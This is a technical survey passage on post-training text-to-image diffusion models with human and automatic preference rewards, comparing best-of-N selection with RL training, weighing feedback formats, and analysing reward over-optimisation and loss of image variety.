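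The overall gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If half of them had asked for a position, the second check's results would imply a gap of about 19 points.

### Why the automatic judges erred in opposite directions

On the images from the first human check, best-of-16 was 10.8 points behind the trained model when scored by the detector, about twice the gap that people found. It was 0.5 points ahead when scored by the vision-language judge.

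The detector was biased towards the trained model. Among images that people called correct, it accepted 89.7% from the trained model but only 78.9% from best-of-16. Most of the difference came from prompts that mention colours, and the detector uses the same colour classifier as the training reward. The trained model may have learned to produce colours that the classifier recognises easily, but this does not fully explain the bias, which remained when Bhatnagar substituted a different colour classifier.

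The vision-language judge was biased towards best-of-16. It accepted 95.0% of the correct images from both sources, but it also accepted 34.7% of the incorrect images from best-of-16, compared with 18.8% of those from the trained model. This happened because a similar kind of model had already scored each best-of-16 image above 15 others, so when the image was wrong, the mistake was often one that such models miss.

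A short calculation shows how this hides the gap. The share of images that the judge accepts is the share of correct images times its acceptance rate for those, plus the same product for wrong images:

best-of-16: 0.704 · 0.950 + 0.296 · 0.347 ≈ 0.77

one trained image: 0.759 · 0.950 + 0.241 · 0.188 ≈ 0.77

The detector's bias matters for much of the research on GenEval because the same kind of detector often supplies both the training reward and the final score. On the prompts with familiar objects, the official GenEval code and the training reward measured gaps of 10 to 17 points, while people judged them to be 6 or 7 points. Published GenEval gains may therefore overstate how much better the trained models are than careful selection among samples.

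### What training adds to each skill

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) measured pass@k separately for GenEval's six skills. Both models generated 32 images for each of the 553 official prompts, none of which was in the training set. An image passed only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object, which is stricter than the official rule and lowers both models' scores.

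| Skill | Untuned, one image | Untuned, pass@32 | Trained, one image | Trained, pass@32 | Untuned images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Two coloured objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | more than 128 |
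| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 31 |

On the first four skills, one image from the trained model matches the best of 4 to 10 from the untuned model, and pass@32 hardly changes. Zhang and Liu call this "sharpening", because training makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. The result is only weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, because the untuned model already solved 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills within 32 attempts, leaving almost nothing new to learn.

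Spatial relations improved in a different way, which Zhang and Liu call "unlocking". Training raised the success rate from 16% to 94%, while the untuned model reached only 89% with 128 attempts per prompt. The untuned model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 relation prompts, and the trained model succeeded on these 93% of the time. The main problem was the layout. For "a dog right of a tie", the untuned model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. When it drew both objects for one of these 31 prompts, it arranged them correctly 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

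Picking the best of several samples can provide much of the gain from training on some skills but not on others. Choosing from eight images from the untuned model with the detector used in the reward recovered 90% of the gain on skills other than spatial relations, but 41% on spatial relations. The overall figure of 31 images from the untuned model is a poor guide to either case. Zhang and Liu had no human judgements, but Bhatnagar's labellers found the same division between position prompts and the rest.

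Bhatnagar's deeper sampling also shows that the untuned model can sometimes solve prompts described as "unlocked" by training. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, only the trained model solved 20 prompts, and only the untuned model solved 3. With 1,024 attempts, the untuned model solved 10 of those 20. For these 10, training made successes common that had occurred once in several hundred images, which still helps because few users would generate that many.

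### How training can reach prompts without successes

A GRPO group with no success cannot show the policy how to succeed. If a prompt's success rate is p, the chance that a group of G images contains no success is

(1 − p)^G

Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 images. At a success rate of 0.16, the average for spatial relations, only 1.5% of groups contain no success. At a rate of 0.01, 79% do. Success rates vary widely between prompts, and nearly a third of the relation prompts had no success in 32 images from the untuned model.

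A group without a success can still provide a training signal because the GenEval reward gives partial credit. An image with both objects in the wrong arrangement scores 0.75, and an image with an object missing scores less. From such a group, the policy can learn to draw both objects but not where to put them.

Zhang and Liu attribute the rest to all prompts sharing one network. When the model succeeds at "a cup left of an umbrella", the update changes parameters that also affect "a dog right of a tie". This should help when many prompts fail for the same reason, some of them already produce successes, and training includes enough of them. Spatial relations meet all three conditions and made up 41% of the prompts sampled in training.

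For the prompt "a purple bear", the untuned model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and rejects. Training on other prompts does not change how the model interprets this phrase, and the KL penalty discourages such a change. The model trained with the penalty still failed on this prompt every time, while a version trained without it succeeded every time.

The success rates after training fit this explanation. On relation prompts, they ended between 91% and 100% regardless of where they started. On the other skills, prompts that were harder for the untuned model remained harder for the trained one.

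In a further experiment, Zhang and Liu trained on relation prompts alone and left out 20 kinds of object. After 78,000 images, the success rate on test prompts rose from 17% to 53% when both objects had appeared in training, and from 17% to 40% when neither had. On prompts that the untuned model had never solved, the rate was 45% with objects seen in training and 14% with unseen ones. The model had learned something general about layout, but much of the new ability was tied to the objects in its training prompts. The experiment was a single run on one GPU, and the study did not directly test whether updates from different prompts point in the same direction.

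Bhatnagar has separate evidence that the improvement concerns layout. On 33 prompts with large gains, 89% of the gain remained when the trained model ran only the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the untuned model finished the image. When the untuned model went first and the trained model finished, 30% remained.

### When training pays for itself

Training is a single cost, while best-of-N costs more for every prompt. If training takes H GPU-hours, an image takes g seconds and the picker takes s seconds per image, training becomes cheaper after

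M = 3600 · H / [ N · (g + s) − g ]

prompts. On an A100 GPU, Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image and 0.04 seconds for the picker. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 28.7 seconds per prompt, or 27 more than a single trained image. Dividing the 3.6 million seconds in 1,000 GPU-hours by 27 gives a break-even point of about 134,000 prompts.

The actual compute used for training varies widely. Flow-GRPO's GenEval model took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train, according to the owner of its code repository, which moves the break-even point to 267,000 prompts. Choi and colleagues' faster method needed about 90 GPU-hours on newer hardware. If each of those hours counts as three A100 hours, the break-even point falls to 36,000 prompts.

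The break-even point depends just as much on how many images training replaces. If four images are enough, as they may be when a person picks and the prompt doesn't specify positions, best-of-N adds only 5.4 seconds per prompt, and training that takes 1,000 GPU-hours saves time overall only after about 665,000 prompts. These figures exclude building a reward and failed training runs.

A busy public service would pass all of these thresholds, so training makes sense if the reward matches what users ask for. An artist who needs a few hundred images would do better to generate several candidates for each one and pick the best. A service can also combine the two methods. Applying the same picker to the trained model's samples raised its result from 68.0% to 77.8%.

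### Steering the images while they form

Best-of-N finishes every image, even those that went wrong early. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, reduce this waste with TrailMix. The method starts four images at once and pauses after 10 and 80 of the 100 denoising steps. At each pause it makes a rough eight-step preview of every image, scores the previews with ImageReward, then copies promising images and drops poor ones. TrailMix is designed to sample from the same reward-weighted distribution that DPO targets, but without changing the model's weights.

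On SDXL, with ImageReward as the scorer, TrailMix scored 69.4% on GenEval using 928 network evaluations per prompt. Best-of-4 scored 63.0% with 800 evaluations, and best-of-8 scored 69.2% with 1,600. Much of TrailMix's advantage depends on the scorer. With a general vision-language model in place of ImageReward, TrailMix scored 68.8%, best-of-4 68.3% and best-of-8 73.5%.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested a released Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, in one of the few direct comparisons between DPO and selection. With one image per prompt, the DPO model scored 60.1% on GenEval, up from 55.6% for the untuned model. Picking the best of four images raised the untuned model's score to 63.0% and the DPO model's to 66.2%, so selection alone beat DPO alone, and combining them scored higher than either. The test is somewhat unfair to DPO because DPO's training pairs recorded general preference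 rather than whether objects and counts were correct.

### Preference guidance

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, keep the original generator and use a preference-tuned copy to guide it. At every step, the sampler combines the noise predictions of the two models:

ε_guided = ε_base + w · ( ε_tuned − ε_base )

A weight of w = 0 gives the original model, and w = 1 gives the tuned copy. Larger weights exaggerate what the copy has learned. For example, if the original predicts 0.20 for one value and the copy predicts 0.23, w = 5 gives 0.35. The copy therefore needs only light training, which reduces overfitting. Users can also change w for each image without retraining. In tests on SDXL, scores improved up to a weight of about 6 and then fell as the images became less natural.

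A second version fine-tunes two copies with the ordinary diffusion loss, one on preferred images and one on rejected images:

ε_guided = ε_base + w · ( ε_preferred − ε_rejected )

Neither copy is trained to increase an error, and the push away from rejected images happens only during sampling. This avoids the defect of the DPO loss described earlier, where pushing away from the rejected image can also make the preferred one less likely, although too large a weight can still spoil an image.

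| Average win rate against the untuned model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Guidance with one tuned copy | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Guidance with preferred and rejected copies | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Guidance with one copy did no better than DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and roughly doubled the computation for each image. Generating two DPO images and keeping the better one would take about as much computation, so it would be a natural alternative to compare. Jiang and colleagues also trained a single model to reproduce the guided predictions, which removes the extra computation per image but means the method requires retraining again.

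The same idea can combine several preferences. *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the differences within pairs of existing models, where one model has a wanted trait and the other an unwanted trait. For example, a public model with a strong anime style can serve as the unwanted one to push images towards photographic realism. With five pairs, PickScore rose from 22.11 to 22.48 and the realism score from 3.50 to 4.12. The paper's theoretical analysis also shows that such guidance does not sample exactly from the intended distribution, because combining predictions at each noise level does not give the same result as combining the finished-image distributions and then adding noise.

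### Preference-trained samplers

*D2PO* keeps the whole generator frozen and trains only the sampler's settings, namely the noise levels it visits and the strength of classifier-free guidance at each step. Kim, Choi and Han (2026), in *D2PO*, create a preference pair from the sampler itself. The winner is an image made with about twice as many steps, and the loser is a degraded copy of the current output, for example a blurred one. The loss has the familiar form

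L_D2PO = −E log σ( β · { [ d(x_w, x_ref) − d(x_w, x) ] − [ d(x_l, x_ref) − d(x_l, x) ] } )

Here x is the current sampler's image and x_ref is the image from a reference sampler. The distance d compares the network's noise predictions for two images after adding noise to both. These distances replace the denoising errors in Diffusion-DPO.

With four steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, D2PO raised HPS v2 from 0.219 to 0.224 compared with LD3, an earlier method for choosing noise levels. It also improved FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), from 17.6 to 15.7. With seven steps, HPS v2 was still higher, but FID was slightly worse. No person chose the winners, so the method corrects errors caused by taking few steps and learns nothing directly about human taste. But it could complement best-of-N by reducing the compute needed for each candidate. Training would then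 have to serve more prompts before it saved compute overall.

### Whether the results extend to aesthetic preference

Both November studies mainly concern one generator and tasks with a correct answer. Bhatnagar found a similar gap of 8.1 points on FLUX.1-dev, but only with automatic judges. Aesthetic preference is harder to study this way because pass@k requires a definition of a correct image.

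*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compares the scores of trained and untuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium when the test's own scorer picks the best of up to 128 images per prompt. On GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, the model trained with Flow-GRPO scored 0.235 with one image, against 0.180 for the untuned model. With 128 images, it scored 0.666 against 0.685. In a test of legible text, the trained models' lead shrank as more images were drawn but did not disappear. When the reward was PickScore and the test was HPS v2 on new prompts, the lead stayed about the same for any number of images.

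Their explanation looks at the full range of images that a model produces for a prompt. Let ΔQ(u) be the improvement in score at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the worst image to 1 for the best. The trained model's lead when both models draw N images is

lead(N) = ∫ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

With N = 1, the chance that the selected image comes from the model's best tenth is 10%. With N = 16, it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Training that improves typical images but loses some of the rare best ones therefore helps when only one image is drawn but hurts when the best of many is kept. Preference training also raised the scores of the best images, so it kept its lead as N increased.

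Developers can train a model for users who will pick from several images. Wang and Ying replace GRPO's advantage with a measure of how much each image raises the expected best score in groups of various sizes. Their model scored 0.229 on GenEval2 with one image and 0.700 with 128, beating the untuned model both times.

The trained model's lasting lead on preference scores suggests that selection alone is a weaker substitute for training when the goal is general appeal. Because both models generated the same number of images, the comparison doesn't show how many untuned images it would take to match one trained image. HPS v2 also both picked the images and scored them, and the images it ranks highest out of 128 are the most likely to have scores inflated by its errors.

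## What form of human feedback to collect

The result depends on what people recorded about earlier images, whether a developer trains a generator or picks the best of several images. A rater can choose between two images, rank several, score each one, describe its strengths and faults, or answer a checklist. These forms of feedback differ in how much effort they take and what information they leave out.

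### Pairs and circular preferences

Choosing between two images is quick, and raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 out of 5 means. But the choice doesn't record how much better the preferred image is, why the rater preferred it, or whether both images are excellent or both are poor.

Pairwise comparisons can also record preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose people prefer image A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A score that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A cycle can appear even when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the images A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

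A Bradley–Terry reward model that learned from equal numbers of these comparisons would score A highest, because A wins most often overall. Training would then favour A, although most people prefer C to A. Hu and colleagues avoid the single score by treating training as a two-player game, in which a policy gains when people prefer its image to the other policy's. Policy p₁ maximises the following quantity and p₂ minimises it:

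P( p₁ beats p₂ ) − τ · KL( p₁ ‖ p_ref ) + τ · KL( p₂ ‖ p_ref )

At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing. Without the KL terms, the equilibrium policy in the example produces C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each. No other policy beats this mixture more than half the time, whereas a policy that always produced A would lose to C 60% of the time.

Their algorithm, Diff.-NPO, approaches the equilibrium by playing each new policy against the previous one. The ideal update is

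p_next(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^γ · p_previous(x)^(1−γ) · exp( W(x) / η )

W(x) is the chance that image x beats a sample from the previous policy, η controls how cautious the update is, and γ = τ/η. Estimating W(x) would take many comparisons for every image, so Diff.-NPO instead trains on the best and worst image of each group:

L_Diff.-NPO = −E log σ( s · { [ ē(x_w) − e(x_w) ] − [ ē(x_l) − e(x_l) ] } )

This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with the reference model's error replaced by ē, the blend of the original and previous models' denoising errors described earlier. A squared loss closer to the theory did clearly worse, perhaps because it assumes that labels vary at random with people's preferences, while an automatic judge always labels a pair the same way.

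Compared with online DPO, Diff.-NPO raised the average win rate by 1.5 to 5.0 percentage points across two generators and three sets of prompts. The largest gain was on SDXL with PartiPrompts, from 72.0% to 77.0%. These gains are weak evidence that preference cycles matter, because the judge scored each image by its average rank across five scorers, so the labels within a group could not form a cycle. The blended reference is a simpler explanation, since loosening the tie to the original model also helped on fixed pairs.

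Hu and colleagues cite research from 1954 and 1969 on circular human choices, but experiments with automatic labels cannot show how often people's choices between images are circular. Pick-a-Pic is also of little help, because once a user had chosen image A over image B, the application replaced B with a new image, C. The user therefore never compared B with C, and a cycle cannot be identified without that comparison.

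### Ranked and scored lists

The second version of Pick-a-Pic has only about 59,000 distinct prompts, so many of its pairs share one. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, collect the images for each prompt into a list of up to 30 and train on the whole list at once. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, ignores the human choices and scores every image with PickScore. It then turns the scores r_i in a list of N images into weights:

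w_i = exp( r_i / κ ) / Σ_j exp( r_j / κ ) − 1/N

A small κ gives the top image most of the weight. If the fractions for four images are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, subtracting 1/4 leaves weights of 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15. The second-best image still gets a small positive weight, whereas pairing the best with the worst would leave it out.

Let g_i be the policy's improvement over the reference model on image i, which is proportional to e_ref(x_i) − e(x_i). The loss is

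L_LAIR = E [ −Σ w_i · g_i + (λ/N) · Σ g_i² ]

It is smallest when g_i = N · w_i / (2λ), so every image has a finite target. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the information in a list to test how much of it is useful. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts.

| Feedback and loss | PickScore | ImageReward |
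|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Human pairs, Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.35 |
| Order of the list, RankDPO | 21.64 | 0.40 |
| Order of the list, LAIR | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| Best image only, LAIR | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| All scores, LAIR | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Feedback that identified only the best image produced more than 90% of the full method's gain on both measures. Feedback that gave the full ranking without scores did worse, probably because evenly spaced ranks exaggerate trivial differences between middling images. Longer lists made little difference. In a test on 100 prompts, PickScore was 21.89 with lists of two images and 21.95 with lists of up to 30.

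Using lists therefore explains little of LAIR's lead over Diffusion-DPO. The rest could come from the loss, or from replacing human labels with PickScore's. Wang and colleagues compared LAIR with the released Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on the human labels, so we can't tell from their results which change mattered more. LAIR did improve skills that PickScore does not directly test. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 51.4% with LAIR and 43.3% with Diffusion-DPO, though the gap was smaller on SDXL, at 59.2% and 57.2%.

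### Marks for single images

Scoring each image separately can show whether both images in a pair are good or both are bad. A choice between the two loses this information, since it gives the same label whether the scores would be 5 and 4 or 2 and 1. However, one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and a reward model can't learn which of two images is better from equal scores.

Xu and colleagues compared scores with pairwise choices while developing the rewards for Qwen-Image-2.0. Annotators built one dataset by scoring each image from 1 to 5 for visual quality and for freedom from structural errors and AI artefacts, and another by choosing between two images made for the same prompt. The team trained a reward model on each dataset and used both models in separate reinforcement learning runs. They judged that the scores led to finer texture and fewer artefacts, and adopted scores for all their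 vision-language reward models.

The published evidence does not establish that marks are better than pairwise comparisons. It consists of a handful of sample images for three prompts, without scores. The datasets differed in their instructions as well as in the form of annotation, although Xu and colleagues describe the form as the only difference. Annotators who compared pairs had to consider faithfulness to the prompt first, then distortions, then texture, and beauty last. Those who gave marks did not rate faithfulness, so the reward model trained on their marks could measure mainly appearance. Xu and colleagues point out that strong generators usually satisfy the first two criteria, so texture and beauty decide most pairs. The prompts for the marked images also came from portraits, and the report does not give a source for the other prompts.

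A reward model trained on pairs can score each image separately, as PickScore does, or look at both images and predict the winner. *DyCoRM* (2026) reports that direct comparison consistently worked better than separate scores when both versions learned from pairs. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) found the same for generated driving scenes, where the comparison model chose the preferred image in 95% of test pairs. A comparison model could also represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because it doesn't give each image a fixed score.

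The drawback of pairwise comparison is that covering every pair in a group of G images takes G(G − 1)/2 evaluations, or 276 for a group of 24, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026) therefore uses pairs to train the reward model but scores images one at a time during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that individual scores also let developers filter images against a fixed threshold.

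### Separate strengths and faults

A single vote or score cannot show that a painting has a strong composition but blurred edges. In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with painting experts on a five-level tree of criteria. Its seven main branches, including composition, colour and brushwork, lead to 246 pairs of good and bad attributes. The relevant attributes depend on the picture. For example, a circular composition may be too closed, while a radial one may lack a clear centre. An automated annotator, rather than the experts, used the tree to label the dataset of 10,277 paintings.

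Their training method gets a winner and a loser from a single painting. A copy of the generator first learns to make paintings from a prompt and a list of attributes. Given a noisy painting, this copy predicts the noise twice, once steering towards the good attributes and once towards the bad ones. The final model, which receives only the prompt, trains with a DPO-style loss to move towards the first prediction and away from the second.

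On FLUX, images averaged 5.12 faults with the baseline, 4.40 with DPO and 3.78 with the new method. The automated annotator that counted these faults also labelled the new method's training data, which favours that method. Ten people with training in art or design preferred the new method's FLUX images to DPO's 84% of the time, but the two methods also differ in ways other than how detailed their feedback is.

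A test on SDXL varied only the level of detail in the feedback. Averaging the seven branches into one score left 5.84 faults per image, the same as the baseline. A good-or-bad label for each branch reduced this to 5.27, and the full set of attributes reduced it to 5.18. Most of the benefit came from keeping the seven branches separate, which is encouraging for collecting human labels because seven good-or-bad labels take far less work than hundreds of attributes.

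### Checklists alongside votes

Votes are also a poor guide to whether an image contains everything the prompt asked for, because few votes depend on any particular missing object. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) add checklists, called rubrics, to check this. Their preference reward model was trained on about 5.6 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare images from anonymous models.

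A language model wrote two checklists for each of 10,000 training prompts. One asks whether the requested objects, styles and relations are present, with about 18 questions per prompt. The other asks whether the image avoids unwanted additions. A vision-language model answers the questions during training, and the reward is the share of questions that the image passes. After putting the rewards on a common scale, Ban and colleagues add them with equal weight:

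R = z_votes + z_content + q · z_additions

The switch q is 1 when the prompt calls for strict adherence and 0 otherwise. For example, adding a passer-by to "a country road in an Impressionist style" is a fair creative choice (q = 0), but extra objects would spoil a minimalist design (q = 1). Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not and agreed with the automatic classifier 89.5% of the time, but nobody audited the content questions.

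Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, with DiffusionNFT's update. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained model's images to the untuned model's.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's published mix of rewards | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Content checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Votes and content checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
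| Votes and both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |

Votes and the content checklist together clearly improved the model according to both judges, but neither clearly did so alone. The benefit of the second checklist is less certain, because a clear gain appeared only with Gemini as the judge when the Arena reward model was used, and only with GPT-5.4 when PickScore replaced it. Each result comes from one training run and the checkpoint that scored best on the test prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

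Collecting more votes helped, but with diminishing returns. With both checklists, Gemini's win rate was 53.7% when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. Even the version trained on 10,000 votes slightly outscored the one trained on all the votes without checklists. A team that cannot gather millions of votes could therefore gain more from writing good checklists than from collecting more votes.

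User votes support the combined approach. FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating rose from 1133 to 1202 after further training with detectors for known ways of gaming the reward, and after the weights of two trained models were averaged. The new rating implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons with the untuned model. Ideogram 4, a stronger generator trained with both checklists and an extra reward for legible text, rose from 1204 to 1224, which implies a win rate of about 53%. The reward model was trained on votes from the same site, so the gains could be smaller with a different audience.

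### Reward models built from generators

Two reward models trained on the same human choices can still push a generator in different directions. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) shows this by turning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a reward model. It adds a tiny amount of noise to an image, passes the image through the generator with its prompt, and collects the internal signals from four layers. A small network converts these signals into a score, and the whole system learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

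DiT-Reward combines an image generator with a small network, while HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model. Both were trained on the same data, but DiT-Reward predicted human choices slightly better on all four test sets. On the newest, HPDv3, it was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. It still reached 72.3% when only the small network was trained and the generator was left unchanged, so a model that has learned to make images already contains much of the information needed to judge them.

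The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues used each reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO. Across 18 checkpoints, GPT-5's scores for the images averaged 7.41 out of 10 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the untuned model. Gemini 3 Flash's scores were 7.02, 6.61 and 6.53, in the same order. Training with DiT-Reward made the images more realistic and detailed, but they followed prompts slightly less well, by about 0.1 points. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not fully predict how a reward model will behave in training.

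DiT-Reward can also score images in the compressed form that the generator works with, before conversion to pixels. This took 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. If the generator uses a different compressed form from DiT-Reward, the images have to be scored from pixels, which took 154 milliseconds.

### When raters disagree

All these reward models predict a single shared taste, and training can make the outputs nearly uniform even when only a modest majority prefers them. Suppose 70% of people prefer warm colours and 30% prefer muted ones, and the reference model produces both equally often. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between warm and muted images is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 1, the optimal policy makes warm images 70% of the time. At β = 0.2, it makes them 99% of the time. The Nash game doesn't prevent this, because without its KL terms the equilibrium is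 to make only warm images.

People seem to disagree more about taste than about facts. GenEval's annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, while experts correctly predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices 68% of the time, although the two figures are based on different scoring rules. A shared checklist is therefore probably safer for judging object counts than for judging beauty.

Averaging can also create the cycles that a single score cannot represent. The three raters in the earlier example each have a consistent ranking, so a separate score for each person would fit their choices exactly. LAIR instead replaces people's choices with PickScore's, so a user who likes dark, grainy pictures contributes a label that reflects what the average user would have chosen.

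*Personalize at Test Time* tries to preserve such differences through individual users' histories, and *When Preferences Diverge* through a loss that takes minority preferences into account. Both need data that includes more than majority votes, because individual tastes can't be recovered from those alone. A developer who records which rater made each choice can still average the choices later.

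### Better feedback or a better loss

Better feedback has sometimes helped much more than a better loss. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT's update throughout, and changing the rewards moved Gemini's win rate from 29% to 64%. Diff.-NPO gained at most 5 points over online DPO with the same judge, and the four losses that Choi and colleagues compared under matching conditions reached nearly the same GenEval score. These experiments used different generators and measures, so the comparison is only rough.

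More detailed feedback is not always more useful, though. LAIR gained little from using all of PickScore's scores instead of only which image scored best. When given only the order of the list, its loss reached an ImageReward of 0.58, compared with 0.40 for RankDPO. The large gains came when the new feedback covered something the old feedback had missed, such as whether the requested objects were present.

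Such feedback does not require a complicated loss. DiffusionNFT's update is a weighted regression, and a developer could also add up votes and checklist answers to choose the winner and loser for ordinary DPO. Ban and colleagues did not test that simpler version, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain.

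## Reward over-optimisation and loss of variety

Every reward leaves out something that people care about, and training can raise the reward while making that part of the image worse. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse than the reference model it started from, judged by the standard that matters.

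Training magnifies small scoring errors because the ideal policy under the KL-regularised objective weights each image's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model makes a glossy portrait and a natural one equally often, and people prefer the natural one, but the scorer rates the glossy one 0.3 higher. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes the glossy portrait about 20 times as often as the natural one.

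A policy can also lose variety, so that different random seeds give nearly the same image for a prompt. Loss of variety often appears together with reward over-optimisation, but it can happen even when the reward is accurate.

### What rewards leave out

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro on several rewards and examined the images. Training on HPS, a model of human preference, produced vivid backgrounds and unnaturally saturated colours. Training on an object detector produced plain scenes built around the requested object. With every reward, some images had structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

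They then assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible artefacts. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and an aesthetic scorer did so in 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward was the best of the existing scorers, at 68% with ties counted as half. Training a policy on these scorers therefore puts little or no penalty on artefacts.

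The harm depended on the generator. After the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro was trained on HPS, its GPT-4o scores rose from 0.55 to 0.65 for aesthetics but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for realism and from 0.43 to 0.42 for consistency with the prompt. The one-billion-parameter version improved on all three, perhaps because it had more basic faults to correct.

### Cases where the score rose and quality fell

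Models can also over-optimise a reward that a program can check. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty, using GenEval's detector as the reward. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73, and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Rewarding legible text instead raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.52, meaning the model drew the wrong objects more often.

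Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found the same pattern with three held-out scorers: HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They scaled each scorer's results so that the untuned model scored 1, then averaged the three. When training on GenEval raised the GenEval score to 0.94, the average fell to 0.84. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.80 while the average fell to 0.88, and the images developed horizontal and vertical stripes. When the reward was legible text, lettering filled more of the picture as training went on.

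A reward model trained on millions of real votes can still be over-optimised. Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4 on their vote-based reward model, and the only other reward was for legible text. With Gemini as the judge, the trained model's images won 26.6% of comparisons with the untuned model's. When they trained with PickScore instead, the figure was 33.4%. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so stopping at a different one would not have helped.

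### How variety disappears

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the loss of variety with a simple model. Suppose a prompt has several possible compositions, where composition k makes up a share w_k of the images and earns an average reward r_k. Without a penalty, training changes the shares at the rate

dw_k / dt = w_k · ( r_k − average reward over all images )

A small advantage in reward compounds during training. If two compositions start with equal shares and earn rewards of 0.52 and 0.50, the odds in favour of the first grow as e^(0.02t). After 200 units of training time, the odds are about 55 to 1 and the first composition makes up 98% of the images, even though its reward is only 0.02 higher.

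A KL penalty should stop this before one composition takes over completely. However, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that on-policy training computes the penalty from the policy's own samples, so the penalty can't bring back a composition that has stopped appearing.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as sameness of identity, style, layout and tone.

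### Measuring variety

The usual approach is to generate many images and measure how much they differ. DreamSim, a network built to match human judgements of similarity, gives a perceptual distance between two images, and the average over all pairs is one measure of variety. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images in a set. With λ_i for the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between images, divided by the number of images, it is

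Vendi = exp( −Σ λ_i · log λ_i )

The diversity score for a hundred images ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to 100, if they have nothing in common. Generalised recall measures how much of the original model's range the trained model still covers.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* used these measures to compare its own method, DRIFT, with several others on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward was PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

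| Training | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 43.1 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
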